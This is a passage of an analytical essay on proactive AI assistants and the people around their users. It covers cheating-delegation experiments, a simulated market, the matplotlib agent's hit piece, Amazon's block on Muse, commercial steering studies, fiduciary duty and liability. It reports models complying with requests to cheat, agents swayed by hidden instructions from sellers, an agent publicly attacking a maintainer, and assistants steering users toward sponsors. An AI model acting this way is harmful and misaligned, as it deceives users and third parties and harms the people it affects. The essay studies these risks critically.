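An assistant can also wrong people by lying to them. It might tell the other experienced helper that nobody else is available when it hasn't asked anyone else. The organiser may not have asked for the lie, but she benefits from it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a two as a six earned four extra cents.

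In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Some trained the machine by choosing a set of examples that showed honest reports, occasional cheating or a six every time. Others set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
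|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, and their rates of honesty were very similar to those in the first experiment.

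Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat less when cheating makes them feel dishonest. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, but they can't avoid seeing what they are doing if they have to write "if the die shows one, report six". Even so, about a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated, a drop in honesty that the researchers hadn't expected.

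In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

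Human and AI agents differed more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. When participants wanted full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many human agents refused and reported honestly, although they earned less for it.

A further experiment replaced the die task with an income tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, with 35% going to the Red Cross as tax. The models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating, compared with about 95% in the die task. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

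These results are weaker evidence about an innocent but vague instruction such as "sort out the shifts". People who turned the dial to profit knew what they were choosing, and ordinary language, which can be just as vague, produced far less cheating. The models are also old, and taking a cent from a research budget is different from lying to a friend. The same temptation exists with the rota, though, because an organiser who writes "get noon covered, whatever it takes" can benefit from the result without asking what the assistant told people.

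The experiments also suggest that she could end her instructions with an outright ban on misreporting. Köbis and colleagues tested such a ban, a general reminder about honesty, and a reminder about the particular task, placing each either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's own. The ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. For the rota, it might read, "Do not tell anyone that other people have agreed or refused unless they have."

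Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a general rule would be much easier to apply than a separate ban for every task. Such bans also depend on the person who would gain from the lie. A company could protect recipients better by checking factual claims in outgoing messages against the replies the assistant has received.

Honest requests caused little trouble. Human and machine agents alike overwhelmingly complied when people asked them to report truthfully.

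### When the other side has an assistant too

The caretaker might have his own assistant reply to the organiser's. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, study such dealings in a simulated market. Assistants look for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor for their customers, and other agents represent the businesses. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

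An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. Each customer wants between one and three items and one or two further features, such as outdoor seating. The score is

*customer's benefit = value of the order if it meets every requirement − price paid*

The customer values what she wants at twice its average price. If her meal costs $20 on average, it is worth $40 to her, so she gains $24 by paying $16 for exactly the right meal. If she pays $16 at a restaurant that lacks the outdoor seating she asked for, she loses the $16.

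GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers when they received the three best-matching businesses. When the assistants had to search, the leading companies' models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring the other requirements.

More choice made the results worse. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have held it back.)

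The assistants also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, while the acceptance rate for the third offer was often close to zero. According to Bansal and colleagues, this gave fast replies a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. A caretaker who answers his email after dinner could therefore lose a booking to a worse hall that uses an automatic agent, even if he never chose to compete with software.

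Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' assistants with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to a business that used hidden instructions, so the honest businesses lost those sales.

A customer with a weak model is easier to deceive, so she stands to lose more when the other side is dishonest. This bears on whether the side with the stronger model gains, but it doesn't answer the question for bargaining, because Bansal and colleagues didn't have a stronger model haggle over a price with a weaker one.

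Suppose the venue would open early for £40 and the organiser would pay up to £80. Both sides gain from any price in between, but every extra pound for one comes from the other. If the venue's agent uses a better model and can push the price to £75, the organiser still gets a worthwhile deal and may never suspect that £50 was possible. A good result for one user therefore can't show how well assistants serve everyone, because some of that user's gain may be the other side's loss.

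### The agent that wrote against Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. His work includes reviewing changes that other people propose. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the account was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy tasks for newcomers.

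Shambaugh closed the proposal because the account appeared to belong to an AI agent. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. Willison reports that the agent was running on OpenClaw and its profile was full of the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji associated with that software.

The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh and accused him of gatekeeping. According to the post, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the code was not wrong and broke nothing, and Shambaugh had rejected it because he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors."

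The complaint includes a serious argument that matplotlib's users benefit from faster code whoever wrote it. But a task kept for beginners is also meant to teach someone, and an agent that completes it takes away that chance. Someone also has to review the code. PC Gamer describes matplotlib's volunteers as facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, some copied in by people and some submitted directly by agents. A rule based on who made the proposal takes seconds to apply, whereas judging each proposal on its merits can take much of an evening.

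How far the agent acted alone is less certain. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and warns that people exaggerate what such agents do. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, much of the striking activity came from humans pretending to be AI. The immediate harm to Shambaugh was the same whether or not a person suggested the attack, since he had been publicly accused by name. But he would need to find the person running the agent to be sure of stopping it.

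A second AI error followed when the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with made-up quotations from Shambaugh. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotes. His blog blocks AI agents from copying its text, so the tool may have made up plausible sentences instead. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article.

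Shambaugh was better placed than most people to respond. He had the authority to close the proposal, he recognised the signs of an agent, and his blog had enough readers to make his account heard. If an assistant told eleven volunteers that the twelfth was letting everyone down, the twelfth might have none of these advantages and might not learn what the assistant had written.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

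Amazon had far more power to refuse. It blocked Muse from its shop on the night of September 20, 2026, twelve days after Meta launched the assistant. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse and that Meta had declined. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes the pop-up shown to shoppers who used Muse on the site, which began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

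Amazon objected that Meta hadn't sought permission and that its Muse agent didn't identify itself on Amazon's site. Amazon's terms require an agent to include text that identifies it in its requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and it worried that an undisclosed third party could read their account pages and past orders. It compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which normally need a business to opt in before they sell on its behalf.

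Meta had already addressed the login details at launch, when it said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks the user before sensitive actions, and that a separate monitoring agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends online. These measures protect the user, but they don't identify Muse to Amazon. Companies have a reason not to declare their agents, because declared agents are easy to block.

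A shopper could also fairly say that the account and the money are hers. If she may ask a friend to log in and order a cash box, it isn't obvious why she may not ask software to do the same. Amazon would reply that Muse is run by another large company, which serves millions of people and can keep what it learns.

American courts have moved between these positions in Amazon's earlier case against Perplexity, an AI company with a shopping agent. In March 2026, a preliminary ruling favoured Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a user's permission was not enough once the website's operator had expressly withdrawn its own. The law firm noted strong counterarguments, including the user's choice to let an agent act on her own account.

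According to Under30CEO's *Agentic Commerce Fight*, the Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling on appeal on August 4. It decided that, under federal anti-hacking law, the person giving the instruction is the one who accesses Amazon's systems, not the company that supplies the agent. On September 10, the court refused to rehear the case. Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of service, which probably explains why the pop-up mentions those terms and not hacking. SC Media instead describes the outcome as a dismissal of the case, but agrees that Amazon may block agents that break its terms.

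Amazon's own tool, Buy for Me, weakens its position that outside agents should need a business's permission first. The tool purchases from other companies' sites unless the brand opts out, so a small shop has to discover it and object. Buy for Me does identify itself, so the shop at least has a chance to notice.

Amazon also has money at stake, since an agent that goes straight to a product can skip the adverts Amazon sells. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on November 25 that the two companies were negotiating and that advertising and search were key issues. They had not reached an agreement, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that outside agents might gain access in return for "a fair exchange of value".

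Other businesses have made different choices. Hindustan Times reports that Walmart, Instacart and Expedia are working with Meta, and that Shopify is making it easier for both Muse and Instinct to buy from its merchants. A village hall can't bargain with Meta directly, as Amazon and Walmart can, so any protection it gets will have to come from the assistant's default behaviour or the law.

### How one user's saved attention becomes other people's work

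Before assistants, the effort of writing messages limited how many messages people sent. An organiser who needed someone to cover at noon would probably have phoned the two people most likely to say yes. Her assistant can write to everyone in the time it takes her to approve the text, but each recipient still has to read the message, check their own diary and reply.

Suppose a phone call takes each person 5 minutes, answering a message takes 3, and approving the text takes the organiser 2.

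| Method | Organiser's time | Helpers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She phones two helpers | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The assistant writes to all eleven others | 2 minutes | 33 minutes | 35 minutes |
| The assistant writes to the two likeliest | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

Writing to everyone saves the organiser 8 minutes but takes 23 more minutes of the helpers' time. She sees only the time she saves, and so does a company that measures success by how much time its users save. Writing to the two people most likely to help is better for both sides, but the assistant has to know who they are, and it may have to write to others if they decline.

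In the simulated market, most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every one it was given. With 100 search results, that means 100 conversations for one meal. If a person answered each enquiry in a minute, the restaurants would spend a total of an hour and forty minutes on one customer. Much of that work would have helped nobody, because contacting more businesses didn't lead to better purchases.

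Bookings impose a different burden, because a table reserved for someone who won't come is unavailable to others. If ten customers each let an assistant book five restaurants and cancel four, the restaurants handle 50 bookings for ten dinners. Hindustan Times reports that Instinct won over some restaurant-booking companies by agreeing to stop its agents from reserving large numbers of tables and cancelling all but one. The agreement shows that the companies took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often agents had done this.

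Extra work from agents is especially hard on volunteers, who can't charge for it or hire someone to do it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* asks readers to imagine agents writing the publication's articles or taking professional exams, both of which depend on volunteers. A humans-only rule reduces the work immediately, but it also excludes people who would have used an agent carefully.

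Assistants can spare recipients effort too. An assistant that has read the helper's email doesn't need to ask her again what time she is leaving. It can put the time, the job and the reply needed into two lines, where a hurried organiser might have sent three confusing messages. It can also stop asking as soon as someone accepts, so the others don't have to answer. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on the assistant understanding the email and stopping at the right moment, and current models are unreliable at noticing needs and watching for replies.

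The argument is stronger when both sides have agents, because a restaurant's agent can answer questions about parking while the staff cook. The market built by Bansal and colleagues partly supports this, since its agents exchanged enough information to find nearly ideal matches when the search was good. But every business had an agent, and the researchers measured how much customers benefited, not how much time restaurant staff saved.

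A caretaker who gets too many automated enquiries may install an assistant just to answer them. It might take him less time than reading them all, but he would be paying for it and checking its work because his customers chose to use assistants. If he doesn't want one, the organiser's assistant can reduce his work by sending one complete enquiry, giving him time to answer, and cancelling promptly if she no longer needs the hall.

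## Whose interests the assistant serves and who answers for its mistakes

The organiser, her helpers, the caretaker and the company that runs the assistant all want different things from it. The company needs subscribers, works with shops and banks, and may one day sell advertising. These interests could influence what the assistant notices and suggests. They also matter when somebody has to pay for its mistakes.

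### Four parties and eight kinds of misalignment

Gabriel and Keeling, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), treat alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the right goals, as a matter between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who don't use assistants. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society and nobody benefits. Researchers often treat alignment more narrowly, as a matter between one person and one system.

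The table applies their categories to the book sale.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It talks the organiser into a simpler sale because simple rotas are easier to get right |
| Assistant | Society | It invents a rise in local thefts so that she accepts its security plan, and she passes the story on |
| User | Society | It reserves three halls for her and cancels two at the last minute |
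| Developer | User | It suggests a partner's paid delivery service when a helper would have lent her van |
| Developer | Society | The company releases it before testing whether it floods small venues with enquiries |
| Society | User | It refuses to help her organise a lawful protest because the authorities dislike protests |
| Nobody | User | A fault deletes the rota |
| Nobody | Society | It offers fewer shifts to people with foreign names |

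A user can also gain at the developer's expense, for example when strong privacy protections deprive the company of valuable data. Gabriel and Keeling think this may be bad business but don't consider it a moral failure.

The word "disproportionately" matters because an assistant that never took the organiser's side would be no use to her. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", within limits set by principles that people agree on through fair public deliberation. They also treat some claims, such as privacy, as rights that an assistant shouldn't weigh against convenience. On that view, the assistant may ask a helper to change her shift, but it may not reveal another helper's hospital scan, however much time that would save. Nobody has held such a deliberation about rotas, so for now developers set most of the limits themselves, often without publishing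 them.

### Why anticipation sharpens the conflict

Gabriel and Keeling say that an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits her when she asks and in the way she expects. A proactive assistant helps before she asks. She did ask for help by switching it on, but that request is so general that almost any suggestion would fit it. If she asks for the cheapest van and gets an expensive one, she can see that something is wrong, but if the assistant suggests a van unprompted, she has no specific request to compare it with.

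The assistant also chooses which of a user's needs to mention. Suppose she has ten real needs in a week, four of which she could meet by buying something, and the assistant can mention only five. If it chooses without regard to sales, it will mention about two purchases. If it puts purchases first, it will mention all four and only one of the other six needs. Every suggestion would still be accurate and useful, so someone who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

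Anticipation can also work against sellers. For example, a dot can notice a price cut and ask the shop to refund the user. The same ability can serve the user or a sponsor, depending on what the company rewards.

### Shops, payments and advertising in 2026

When OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan, it named OpenTable, Instacart, DoorDash, Walmart, Best Buy and Shop among the services dots can use for bookings and orders. OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. A dot can order more easily from a partner, so partners may get more business even if nobody pays for a place in its suggestions, though these partnerships don't prove that dots favour anyone.

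Advertising is a more obvious source of conflict. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began showing ads in February to American adults on the Free and Go plans, and by August it had launched them in Britain and four other countries. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It promises to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Dots users currently see no ads, because Dots require at least the Plus plan, and Plus and the more expensive plans have none.

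Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* quotes a spokesperson who said the company was concentrating on "the organic experience" before considering ads in dots. The spokesperson also said OpenAI doesn't use information from a dot to target ads, including the dot's notes and what it reads in connected apps. When shopping, a dot considers price, availability and reviews, but OpenAI wouldn't disclose how much weight each one gets, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a commercial deal had changed the weights.

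According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, Sam Altman once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday. Other companies were more cautious about ads in early 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic was using its refusal to run them as a selling point and that Google had no current plans for them in Gemini.

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that people tolerate ads they can see. It provides little evidence about hidden steering, because people rarely notice it.

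### How easily an assistant can steer a purchase

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

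| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placement alone had little effect, which is reassuring about ads that are kept separate from the answers. Persuasion was far more effective, and the small drop with labels was not statistically reliable. Hiding the intent weakened persuasion, but it still worked much better than a high place in the search results.

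It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points when participants learned about the sponsorship. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. A real company might pay for promotion because its product doesn't sell well on its merits. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade people, so the experiment is not evidence that any company currently does this.

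*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) examines the question an assistant asks before it recommends anything. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a third feature. If the maker of the comfortable pair is the sponsor, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about the third feature may truthfully answer "comfort" and end up with the wrong pair.

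Li ran 40 test cases with simulated shoppers. With neutral questions, the recommending model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the model writing the questions was instructed to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers got a product that suited their preferences less well, and none got a better one. The recommending model was never told who the sponsor was. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. When asked to assess the questions separately, it did rate them as one-sided.

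The test was small and artificial. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's financial interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed none of the model's choices, so an incentive doesn't automatically bias an assistant. The experiment matters here because choosing what to ask resembles choosing what to notice, and both can steer the user before there is a recommendation to inspect.

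Sellers can influence an assistant even if its maker takes no money from them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers changed prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages, and found large, predictable shifts in what AI shopping agents chose.

Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products, and adding a request of about thirty tokens (a couple of short sentences) removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But a user can add this only when she is already asking for something. With a proactive assistant, she could try a standing instruction to compare every suggested purchase with the cheapest alternative and with buying nothing. That might show that a suggested van is a bad buy, but it wouldn't reveal the five needs that the assistant left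 out to make room for purchases.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, meaning they control something important to another person and must use that control for that person's benefit. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies that provide assistants for long-term use should count as fiduciaries too. The company controls the assistant's memory and behaviour, and the user can't inspect how it uses that control but relies on the company more over time.

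Control alone doesn't make a company a fiduciary, since employers control much of their employees' lives without being fiduciaries. For Lange, the status depends on the company undertaking to act for the user. The company does this by designing the assistant to seem on her side and inviting her to depend on it, and a disclaimer in the small print doesn't cancel the undertaking. He thinks a general assistant already qualifies if someone has used it for months, adjusted it and trusted it with personal details.

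He derives four duties for the company. Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests above the user's. Care requires it to look for harms that the user can't see from her own conversations. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the assistant, and candour requires it to tell her about important changes.

A fiduciary can break the duty of loyalty without causing a loss. A trustee who puts trust money into her own business is in breach even if the investment does well, because she had a conflict of interest. Salvi and colleagues showed that a chatbot can redirect people's choices without measurably reducing how much they value the result. A duty of loyalty would be useful against such steering because the organiser wouldn't have to prove that she had received a worse van.

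Lange requires a company to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise to neutralise it so that it doesn't affect decisions. If neither is possible, the company has to stop the activity. OpenAI could eliminate one conflict by promising never to sell places in dots' suggestions. To neutralise it, the company could separate the people who sell ads from those who train dots, record the reasons for design decisions and let outsiders review them.

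Critics object that a company's duty to users conflicts with its duty to shareholders. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this problem against an older proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. Lange replies that loyalty allows a company to make money as long as it doesn't sacrifice users' interests to do so. He also limits his proposal to long-term assistants. That answers only part of the objection, because he concedes that companies may train assistants on the same engagement measures that bring in revenue, and that current methods struggle to separate the two. If they can't, his theory requires the company to stop, which its critics would call unrealistic.

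Duties to different people can also conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes loyalty to the user except when an action would break the law. That exception is too narrow for the rota, since it usually isn't illegal to tell a friend that nobody else can cover her shift without having asked anyone else. If two organisers want the same hall, the company can't be fully loyal to both. A law firm can decline one of the clients, but a company with millions of users can't turn one away every time two of them want the same thing. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

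The duty may also be too vague to follow, because the organiser's interests include her time, the sale's takings and her friendships. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends a "best interests" standard on the grounds that instructions are always incomplete, and pairs the general duty with specific rules. For an assistant, one rule might be never to hide a payment from a seller. Such rules make the duty easier to apply, but they bring back the gaps that the general duty was supposed to fill. The law also makes the duty stronger for some roles than for others. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) contrasts trustees, who have heavy obligations, with the providers of stock market indexes, who owe investors far less.

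Some doubt that the comparison fits at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law, the law about people who act for others, mainly guards against the agent's self-interest, and that evidence of self-interest in AI systems is limited. Lange avoids this difficulty by placing the duty on the company.

Enforcement is the most serious problem. Khan and Pozen doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across a huge platform, and feared that the reassuring label would displace stronger regulation. Lange wants independent reviewers who can see the training data and publish what they find, and he proposes the duty as an addition to regulation. But reviewers couldn't detect bias in what the assistant left out from a log of its suggestions alone, so the company would also have to keep a sample of the needs the assistant considered but didn't mention. Those records would contain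 even more information about the organiser's private life.

### Who answers for a booking nobody asked for

Suppose the assistant reads that someone has to move the books from a garage to the hall, and hires a van for Saturday at £90. It missed a message from a helper offering her own van. Dots ask before every purchase, but the same mistake could happen with an assistant that has standing permission to make bookings, or with a free reservation that carries a cancellation fee.

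The van company will say it has a contract with the organiser. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the deal. The federal E-Sign Act gives such contracts similar protection, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So she can't escape the contract just because a program made it, but she can dispute whether the booking was legally hers. If she allowed bookings under £100, it probably was. If she forbade them, she has a better argument, but the van company couldn't see that rule and may have had good reason to rely on what it saw. English courts would apply ordinary contract law to the same questions.

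Ferreira separates the person whose mandate an agent acts under from the "owner", who keeps it running and can shut it down. A commercial assistant acts under its user's mandate, but the company is its owner. Under his scheme, the organiser is responsible for the van if her standing mandate covered it. But an assistant that looks for things to do will keep reaching cases its user never considered, where it is unclear whether the mandate applies.

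Undoing the van booking may be difficult too. British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase, such as a cash box, within 14 days, but the rule excludes vehicle hire for a specific date. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* lists cancellation rights and compulsory disclosures among the areas where using agents could lead to breaches of consumer law. If a van company displays its cancellation terms and only a program reads them, it isn't obvious that the customer has been informed.

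The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. According to this guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. So if the van company's own booking agent gave the wrong price, the van company couldn't blame its software supplier. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

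The guidance also matters for companies that sell assistants, because the user is their customer. In its example of a service that finds deals, the CMA expects the business to disclose how it ranks results, how much of the market it has searched and any links with suppliers. An assistant that favoured a partner's vans without disclosing the link would probably not meet that expectation.

It is less settled what happens when a user's own assistant goes too far. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". In a case study of a shopping agent, it lists clear liability for acts outside the customer's instructions as a safeguard, which suggests that such liability isn't clear yet. The van example shows a further difficulty, because the organiser gave no instructions about vans that the assistant could have broken.

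A fair division would depend on why the booking was wrong.

| What happened | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|
| She allowed bookings and never recorded the helper's offer anywhere the assistant could read | The organiser |
| The offer was in her email and the assistant missed it | Mostly the assistant's maker |
| The assistant ignored a rule to ask first | The maker |
| It chose the van because of an undisclosed partnership | The maker, and the partner if it took part |
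| The van company's site hid a charge or gave the wrong date | The van company |

The second row is debatable, because the organiser accepted some risk when she gave a standing permission. But only the maker can get the assistant to read more carefully. The maker can also spread the cost. If one booking in 500 is wrong and each mistake costs £90, refunding them all costs 18p per booking. Without refunds, a few unlucky users each lose £90, which is too little to sue over, so the maker has little financial reason to fix the fault. A refund scheme would tempt some users who had changed their minds about a van to claim they never wanted it, so the maker would need a reliable record of what each user had allowed.

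The EU's AI Act does little to settle this dispute. Its human oversight rules will require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their output, avoid relying on them too much and stop them. The Act defines high risk mainly by use. Its list includes managing workers, for example with software that allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, but not booking a van for a book sale. A supermarket's rota system could therefore be covered, while a volunteer's probably isn't. The duties on those who use high-risk systems also exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A separate rule requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That would help the helpers, but neither this rule nor the oversight rules determine who pays the £90.

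### Do people with better assistants gain at others' expense?

In January, about 95% of ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users were on the free plan, according to Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users*. Dots are available only on paid plans, so most ChatGPT users don't have one.

Whether this harms them depends on what the assistants are trying to get. If a dot finds a shop's lowest price, another customer can usually pay that price too. But when supply is limited, one user's assistant can reduce other people's chances. Suppose 100 people want 20 appointments, and each has a 20% chance of getting one. If ten of them get assistants that book the moment the appointments appear, those ten always succeed. The other 90 compete for the remaining ten places, so their chances fall to about 11%. If everyone then gets an assistant, the chances return to 20%, but everyone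 is now paying for an assistant. A stronger model might give its user a similar advantage in bargaining.

Assistants could also reduce inequality. The CMA suggests they may help people who find it hard to compare tariffs or switch providers, including vulnerable consumers. These people may have the most to gain, but many can't afford a subscription.

OpenAI argues that advertising could pay for wider access. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of a company that sells both ads and subscriptions, points out that ads can reduce how much of a model's ability turns into useful help, for instance when a sponsored comparison favours a product that suits the user less well. A more capable model can also match ads more closely to what people want, so the ads become more valuable as the assistant improves. If proactive assistants come to the free plan with ads inside their suggestions,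 wealthier users could pay for an assistant that puts their interests first, while poorer users get help partly shaped by advertisers.

In a summary of the 2024 report, also called *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) warn that thousands of assistants might try to book the same service at once and crash it. They want assistants to coordinate with one another and with the service, and they want developers to consider people who don't use assistants. Meanwhile, a clinic or a village hall can draw lots among everyone who applies by a deadline, so that speed gives no advantage, or keep some places for people who phone.

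## Keeping the skill and judgment to take the work back

A user can cancel an assistant that becomes too expensive or starts to favour sponsors. She then has to do the work herself, and after two years of delegating it she may do it badly.

The organiser could have come to depend on her assistant in three ways. She might have forgotten how to make a rota, including which swaps tend to cause further gaps. She might still know how but no longer notice when the rota needs changing, because she has stopped reading helpers' emails for anything that could affect Saturday. Or she might see the gap and know several ways to fill it, but have no view of her own on whether fairness to newcomers matters more than a well-run cash desk.

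She would discover a lost skill as soon as she tried to use it. If she had stopped noticing problems, she would find out when one affected her. She might never discover that she had lost her own judgment, because the assistant's priorities would seem obviously right to her.

### Handing over the job of remembering

The closest controlled evidence on handing over remembering and monitoring comes from experiments on intention offloading, which means setting up an external reminder, such as a phone alert, for something you intend to do later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research. In the basic task, people drag ten numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box on a screen, but are told at the start to treat one differently, for instance to drag circle 3 to the top. They can keep this in mind, or they can immediately move circle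 3 next to the top edge, so that its position reminds them when its turn comes.

People set more reminders when they had to remember three instructions instead of one, and when arithmetic problems interrupted them. Setting more reminders made sense, because their unaided memory was also worse in those conditions. How well people did in this task weakly predicted whether they would remember to visit a web page for small bonuses over the following week.

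A later version puts a price on reminders. Participants earn 10 points for each instruction they carry out from memory, and fewer if they choose reminders. Reminders are worth choosing when

*points offered with reminders > 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders*

In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, participants were right about 60% of the time from memory and 96% with reminders. Someone with those averages would score higher by using reminders whenever a correct response with them earns more than 6.3 points.

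Studies of this kind have consistently found that people choose reminders more often than is optimal. One reason is that they underrate their own memory. But people still used too many reminders after researchers had made them overconfident with easy practice and praise. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that they also wanted to avoid mental effort. People also tended to keep using whichever method the researchers had made them use first. Training can help. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) used just five practice trials, in which people predicted their own performance.

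"Too many" here means only that people earned fewer points than they could have. Giving up a few points for a rest from having to remember things may be a good choice.

In one experiment in the review, using reminders didn't affect how well people later remembered without them, at least in the short term. Gilbert and colleagues think fears of lasting harm are overstated and point out that refusing help has drawbacks too. In one study, people forgot roughly 45% of the things they intended to do when relying on memory, and roughly 5% when using reminders.

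People do much worse when they expect a reminder and it doesn't come. Dupre and Ball (*Let it go*, 2026) had 320 students sort strings of letters into words and non-words. When a target word such as DUNE appeared, the students had to press the space bar and type its partner, MANOR. In the first session, everyone who had been promised reminders received them. Before the second, the researchers told some students that reminders were certain to appear, told others that there was a 50% chance, and didn't mention reminders to the rest. They then withheld the reminders from some of the students who expected them.

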